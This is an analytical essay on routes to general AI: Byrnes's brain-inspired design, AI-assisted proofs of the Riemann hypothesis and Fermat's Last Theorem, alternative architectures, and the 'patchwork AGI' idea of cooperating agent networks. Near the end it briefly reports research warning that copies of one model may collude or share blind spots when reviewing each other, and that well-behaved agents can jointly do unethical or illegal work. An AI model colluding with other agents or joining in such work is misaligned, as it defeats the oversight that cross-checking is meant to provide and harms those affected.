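This weakens Greenblatt's point, but not by much. Byrnes has no experience of training language models and says the comparison isn't strong evidence. His breakdown is only plausible, and he couldn't quantify the effect of the methods that let models handle long texts. He also leaves reasoning training out of the efficiency figures, though it greatly improved models' abilities. The claim that the next design will need little data and compute is one of the disputed guesses, so it can't also be evidence for a sudden takeoff.

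### Will language models get there first?

Byrnes thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them, and that everyone will find out "quite soon". He acknowledges that he could be wrong and is glad that other people are preparing for that possibility.

Byrnes's example of what current AI systems can't do is to conceive a business, start it and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. One reader objected that almost no human can do this either. Byrnes replied that he wasn't defining AGI, but wanted an example so far beyond current systems that nobody could mistake a high exam score for general intelligence. It's a good illustration but a poor test, because an AI could transform most jobs, including AI research, and still fail it.

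The same discussion contains a more useful, though unintended, prediction. A reader asked whether models might learn to solve problems that people can't, by practising with automatic checks such as Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Byrnes maintained that language models' power came almost entirely from imitation, and said that time would tell. Another reader, who did a lot of mathematics, said in mid-2025 that OpenAI's o3 failed more than 95% of the time when asked to prove anything nontrivial.

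### The Riemann hypothesis, before and after

Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to explain how an important idea could stay hidden. Nobody had found a proof, despite a million-dollar prize. He didn't think this meant that the proof must be extraordinarily complicated, or that companies would have found it by spending billions. Some proofs take a very long time to discover but look simple afterwards.

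In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described an attempt at the hypothesis by its AI, Claude, which failed but improved a known result on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 20 November, a little over three months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude.

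Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) reported that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had published it as millions of lines of Lean instead of a written paper. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) called it "unreadable to humans" in its headline. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

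The analogy still works in one respect. A proof went undiscovered for 167 years, even though many brilliant people had good reasons to look for it, and then appeared within months of a failed attempt. An algorithm could stay hidden in the same way, so a lack of visible progress wouldn't be a reliable sign that its discovery was far off.

In other respects the proof now supports Byrnes's opponents. He had doubted that billions of dollars from companies would necessarily solve the problem, but a company that had spent billions on AI did help solve it. The discoverer was a mathematician using one of the world's most capable AI systems, not an isolated genius with a new idea and a laptop. And if a language model can help prove something that no human had managed to prove, language models aren't strictly limited to existing human knowledge, at least where a computer can check the answers.

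The evidence on simplicity is mixed. The first version of the proof had about 17 million lines of Lean, but a version posted five days later had only 76,000. So the first successful solution to a problem can be far more complicated than necessary. If the same is true of intelligence, a design much smaller than today's huge language models might exist. But 76,000 lines is still a very long proof, and a theorem about prime numbers doesn't show how complicated a mind has to be.

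### Could AI agents find the next design?

The proof matters most for the objection that language models will discover whatever replaces them. Byrnes expected them to remain useful tools, like search engines or programming libraries. That now looks like an underestimate in mathematics. Research on learning algorithms is somewhat similar, because a researcher can test a new algorithm by training a small system and measuring how well it learns. If Byrnes is right that his design needs little compute to train, AI agents could try thousands of candidates.

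AI researchers would still need to recognise a promising design. A proof checker can show whether a proof is correct, but Byrnes expects early versions of his design to do worse than existing AI on almost every test, so a search that keeps whatever scores best might discard the right idea. He also notes that people designed all the major learning algorithms so far by reasoning and experiment, not by blind search. But AI agents can reason about experiments too, so this counts against blind search more than against AI researchers.

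His other reply is that he doesn't much care who makes the discovery, because the world after it would be just as dangerous. That's reasonable for someone working on safety, but who makes the discovery matters a great deal for the number of builders. If finding the design takes millions of hours of work by AI agents, the companies with the most computers will probably find it first. They would then have the private lead and be able to run the most copies.

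### Companies looking for a successor

Several groups agree with Byrnes that language models lack something essential, though they differ on what it is.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta to start a company called Advanced Machine Intelligence. When he announced it in November 2025, he said it would build systems that understand the physical world, have lasting memory, and can reason and plan complex actions. In his preferred design, a model learns from video to predict an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every pixel.

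The best-known evidence for this approach is V-JEPA 2, a model his former colleagues at Meta released in June 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan a robot arm's movements to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down somewhere else, succeeding in 65 to 80% of attempts. A model built this way can therefore learn something useful about objects from watching, but it is still far from inventing a science.

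David Silver, a leading researcher behind AlphaGo, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. He wants to build what he calls a "superlearner", which would learn from its own experience rather than from human text. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, he and Richard Sutton argued that learning from human data was approaching its limits. AlphaGo Zero is still the clearest demonstration of this approach, but it had a perfect simulator, and every game had a definite winner. The company's main problem will be finding substitutes for both in the rest of the world.

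The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta and is now a separate non-profit, is closer to Byrnes's starting point. Its researchers try to reproduce the cortex's repeating units directly. Their open-source system, Monty, learns to recognise household objects by moving a sensor over them, as a person might with a fingertip. It can learn from few examples and keep learning, which is difficult to achieve with language models, but recognising a mug is the kind of small demonstration Byrnes expects for years before anything dramatic happens.

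LeCun's and Silver's companies each raised about a billion dollars in 2026. Investors are therefore no longer ignoring the alternatives, and Christiano's argument that investment pays for the intermediate steps applies to them more than it did to the Go programs of 2015. The funding also makes it less likely that AGI will come from a small project in a basement. A company with a billion dollars and a promising algorithm will rent thousands of chips to see what a less efficient version can do, rather than wait until the algorithm fits on one graphics card.

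## General intelligence as a network of agents, 2025 to 2026

LeCun, Silver and Byrnes all think general intelligence needs a better design than the language model. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested in December 2025 that it might not need a new design. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that existing agents might together cover the whole range of mental work, once enough of them can find one another and divide up tasks. It draws heavily on Drexler's work on AI services, but it is mostly about an unplanned network.

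### How the parts would add up

The same AI model may answer a doctoral-level question and then fail at something easy. Developers partly make up for this unevenness with scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a sequence of steps. Scaffolding for legal research makes an agent better at that work and sometimes worse at other things, so agents built on similar models can end up with different skills.

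Tomašev and colleagues illustrate how such agents could combine with the example of a financial report:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the job and asks Agent B for information.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends.
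5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The group can do financial analysis that none of its members can, but only because the example gives the search tool to B and the ability to run code to D. Many agents on sale in 2026 have both, and one of them could follow the same steps alone. The example would support the hypothesis only if the group beat a single agent that had all the tools.

The economic argument is that the most capable models are too expensive for most jobs. A company won't pay for one to sort invoices if a cheaper model sorts them well enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents, and for routers that send each job to a suitable one. Tomašev and colleagues think specialists may stay slightly cheaper even if the best models become much cheaper.

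That advantage could be short-lived, though. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. At that rate, a specialist that costs a tenth as much as a general model could lose its advantage in about a year, unless its makers keep rebuilding it on newer models.

Agents with different owners also need a common way to exchange messages. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives agents a standard way to use tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets them describe their skills and pass work to one another. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, but it could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it if connecting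 them becomes almost free. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will eventually consist only of agents.

### Why nobody might notice

An open network offers no single system to test, and its abilities change whenever someone connects a new agent.

Suppose general intelligence means competence at 1,000 kinds of job, and a network of agents can do 600 of them. If each new agent adds one or two, no single addition will look like the arrival of AGI. The change could also be sudden, if agents capable of the other 400 jobs are already in the network and someone introduces a better orchestrator that sends them the right work. Tomašev and colleagues think the network might not even need an orchestrator if agents can borrow or buy skills from one another directly.

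They therefore propose to test groups of agents. A network would count as general if it routinely solved tasks that none of its members could solve alone, across a wide enough range of mental work. They suggest tracking:

- the hardest tasks that the most capable groups can do
- how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability
- whether stable clusters of agents form that exchange a lot of information.

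This test requires access to the traffic between agents, which their owners may want to keep private. It can also mislead as individual agents improve, because fewer tasks remain that only a group can do, so a network could become more capable while looking less like a patchwork.

The test is also harder to apply when a network hires people for physical work or narrow expert jobs. Tomašev and colleagues would still call such a network patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work. An ordinary company whose managers use AI wouldn't qualify.

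### Arguments from societies and experts

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea of a single mind bootstrapping itself to superintelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that every earlier intelligence explosion created a new kind of social unit, without improving individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member's lifetime. The system of grain accounts in Sumer worked even though the scribes who kept them didn't understand what they did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next explosion to come from billions of people interacting with an even larger number of AI agents.

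The analogy is good evidence that a group can do things none of its members understand. It is much weaker evidence about which approach will work better for AI developers, because they have options that early societies lacked. Nobody could give a scribe a brain ten times as large or make a thousand copies of the best scribe, but developers can train larger models and copy them.

Evans and colleagues also cite their own experiments on reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. They found that the models' reasoning resembles a conversation between people with different perspectives who question and check one another, and that encouraging this made the models more accurate. Models rewarded only for right answers came to reason this way more often. But this happens inside one network, much like Minsky's society of mind, so if anything it suggests that a single model can get some of the benefits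 of a group.

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, draws a different analogy, to human experts. He is replying to the view that a huge collection of specialised abilities wouldn't be real intelligence, because real intelligence does a lot with a few general ideas. Kilov thinks people rarely work that way. In one set of experiments, people read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once, then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without damaging the tissue around it. The same approach works if many weak rays are aimed at the tumour from different directions, but in one version only 3 of 15 people found this solution without a hint. Experts aren't much more flexible. Neurologists do badly at diagnosing heart patients, and radiologists are no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a crowd.

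Kilov concludes that if this counts as intelligence in people, millions of specialised modules could count as general intelligence too. This is reasonable as a point about definitions, but it doesn't show that anyone will build such a collection or that it would work better than one large model. Kilov also omits that the neurologist could have trained as a cardiologist instead. A collection of modules would need some way to add new ones, as Drexler's services could.

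### A mathematical argument

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to prove that a system of agents will learn better than a single model. In simplified form, they argue as follows:

1. Real tasks fall into separate families. Inputs can vary in D ways overall, but within one family they vary in only d ways, where d is much smaller than D.
2. A single model has to use one set of parameters for every family, so it settles on a compromise that is ideal for none of them.
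3. With N training examples, the single model's error falls as N^(−1/D), while a specialist's falls as N^(−1/d).
4. A system that sends each task to the right specialist therefore learns much faster.

If D is 20 and d is 5, the single model needs about a million times as much data to halve its error (2^20), while each specialist needs 32 times as much (2^5). Liao and colleagues also allow for tasks that go to the wrong specialist. An intermediate number of agents works best, because too few allow little specialisation and too many produce routing errors that outweigh the benefits.

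Most of the result comes from the third step, which is also the least convincing. It assumes that the specialists benefit from the way tasks divide into families but that the single model learns as if there were no such structure. But a large network can discover that structure on its own. Many language models now contain "expert" subnetworks, like the Google network that Drexler cited, and Liao and colleagues count the success of these subnetworks as support for their premise. It does support the premise, but the experts are all parts of a single model.

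The proof also requires the families to be fairly separate, but Google's single network for 12 language pairs suggests that related tasks can share a lot. Liao and colleagues report no experiments of their own. They accept that real teams of agents often fail, and attribute this to poor design. That may be true, but it makes their claim hard to test, since anyone can blame a failure on the team's design.

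### Teams against single agents

Comparisons between teams and single agents are often unfair, because several agents usually do more computing than one. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested both on questions that required several facts in sequence, with the same budget of thinking tokens, which models use for intermediate reasoning. With 500 thinking tokens, single agents got 39% right on average, and the best kind of team, in which two agents debated, got 38%. Single agents were also the best or statistically tied for best at every larger budget. Teams led only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

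Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that team members write on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing tells you about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises.

The inequality is only a limited argument against teams. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that models often use long texts badly, so a good summary may help in practice. The inequality also doesn't account for the computation needed to get an answer from the information. For example, a large number completely determines its prime factors, but a message that lists them can save the reader a huge amount of computing. In a network with many owners, there may also be no agent allowed to see all of C.

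Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested longer tasks, in which agents had to act and respond to the results. They compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team consisted of copies of one model, and had the same tools as the single agent. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score:

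| Task | Single agent's score | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The financial task closely resembles the example Tomašev and colleagues gave. One agent studied news and regulation, another read company filings, a third looked at the effects on operations, and an orchestrator combined their findings. Because the single agent also had every tool, the gain must have come from how the team organised the work. This result is the best experimental support for the patchwork hypothesis so far.

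In Minecraft, however, dividing a simple task among several agents added overhead. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, putting six blocks in place and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, and then used much of its budget on messages about the task.

Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all the tasks. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If so, better models will make teams less useful for any particular task, although people will also attempt harder tasks. The rule is approximate, since some teams improved on the single agent's 63% success rate at office work.

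The compute wasn't perfectly equal either. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of reasoning rounds but report that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens to perform equally well. Their teams had at most four agents, and the models were much weaker than the best ones at the end of 2026. Neither study tested a job far too large for one agent to keep track of.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

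In August 2026, Anthropic used a team of AI agents to write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The work took 11 days. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has led an effort since 2024 to rewrite the proof in Lean, which people expected to take years.

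Dozens of agents did the work, all running the same general-purpose research model. Together they wrote about six billion tokens. The finished proof contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would have needed almost two years just to write that many tokens.

The first attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of mathematical statements, each linked to the ones its proof relies on. An agent can prove an open statement by assuming the statements it relies on, while other agents are still proving those. This let the agents work in parallel without each having to remember the whole project.

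Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how agents divided the work of writing statements, checking one another's statements and proving them. Where possible, they checked a statement before trying to prove it, because an agent could waste days on a false one. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma by arguing that it was true, but another worked through a specific case, found a counterexample and stopped the lemma before any agent had tried to prove it. Late that evening, an agent proved the last open statement, and everything that depended on it was complete within seconds.

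People chose the goal and wrote its one-line statement in Lean. During the run they occasionally set priorities, for instance by asking the agents to "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon", but they wrote no other mathematics. The agents did rely on a lot of earlier human work. They followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument, used Lean's existing library, and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects, one of them Buzzard's.

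The platform also came partly from outside Anthropic. DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, reports that Tianyi Peng and Shuze Chen built it with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. Peng also works at Anthropic and directed the run.

According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, since the theorem was already proved. We learn more about organisation, because the agents failed until they had a good shared record of their work. But this wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic doesn't report giving a single agent the same platform and two years' worth of tokens. The team clearly saved a lot of time, but it's less certain whether it could do something that one agent couldn't do with enough time.

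### Many workers, one model

The Fermat run was distributed only in the sense that many agents shared the work. One company trained the model, ran the copies and chose the goal. Even the division of labour was shallow, since the agents that checked statements and the ones that proved them were the same model doing different jobs. Genewein and colleagues think this is typical. They describe specialisation in today's groups of agents as "often superficial" and attribute many of the gains to working in parallel. (Matija Franklin worked on both their paper and the one that proposed patchwork AGI.)

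The same objection applies to an open network with thousands of owners. If most of its agents run on two or three base models, the companies behind those models largely determine what the network can do, what it costs and who may use it. One update to a base model could change thousands of supposedly independent agents at once. Tomašev and colleagues mention an advantage of using copies of the same model, which is that they may be less likely to pursue conflicting goals.

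Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. ZenML's *Multiagent AI Systems in Production*, which summarises Anthropic's research on interacting agents, lists similar decision-making and collusion among the problems. If each reviewer misses 10% of false statements, two fully independent reviewers would both miss only 1%. But if half of those misses come from a blind spot that every copy shares, no number of copies will get the rate below 5%. The Fermat team had some protection because every proof was checked by Lean, which isn't a copy of Claude, but most jobs have no checker that reliable.

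The best reply is that organisation can add abilities that no copy has alone. Kim and colleagues' financial teams were made up of copies of one model, yet the best kind of team raised the average score from 35% to 63%. Copies can also become different through experience. On the tenth day of the Fermat run, an agent took a little over two hours to finish a step that another had expected to take weeks. It was that fast mostly because it had already worked out the hard part in a proof a few days earlier. The two agents had started out identical but had since done different work.

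Genewein and colleagues describe how this could become a form of recursive self-improvement. Specialisation saves resources, which can be used to run more agents, and a larger group can specialise further. But they consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical agents can gain beyond the benefits of working in parallel. Some new abilities may also be unwelcome. Shen, Zhu and colleagues warn that well-behaved agents can do unethical or illegal work as a team.

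I think this reply works as a claim about architecture. A well-organised group of copies can be more capable than any one of them, so general ability could belong to the group. But control is just as concentrated if one company owns both the model and the organisation.

Outsiders can also organise agents, however. Prove2Me is an open platform, and Anthropic's researchers also tried it with three ordinary consumer subscriptions. In three days, the agents running on those subscriptions formalised a proof that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. A small group could therefore organise a capable team of agents without training a model, though it would have to rent copies of one or use an open model that is some months behind. The company that trained the best model could use the same platform and run far more copies.
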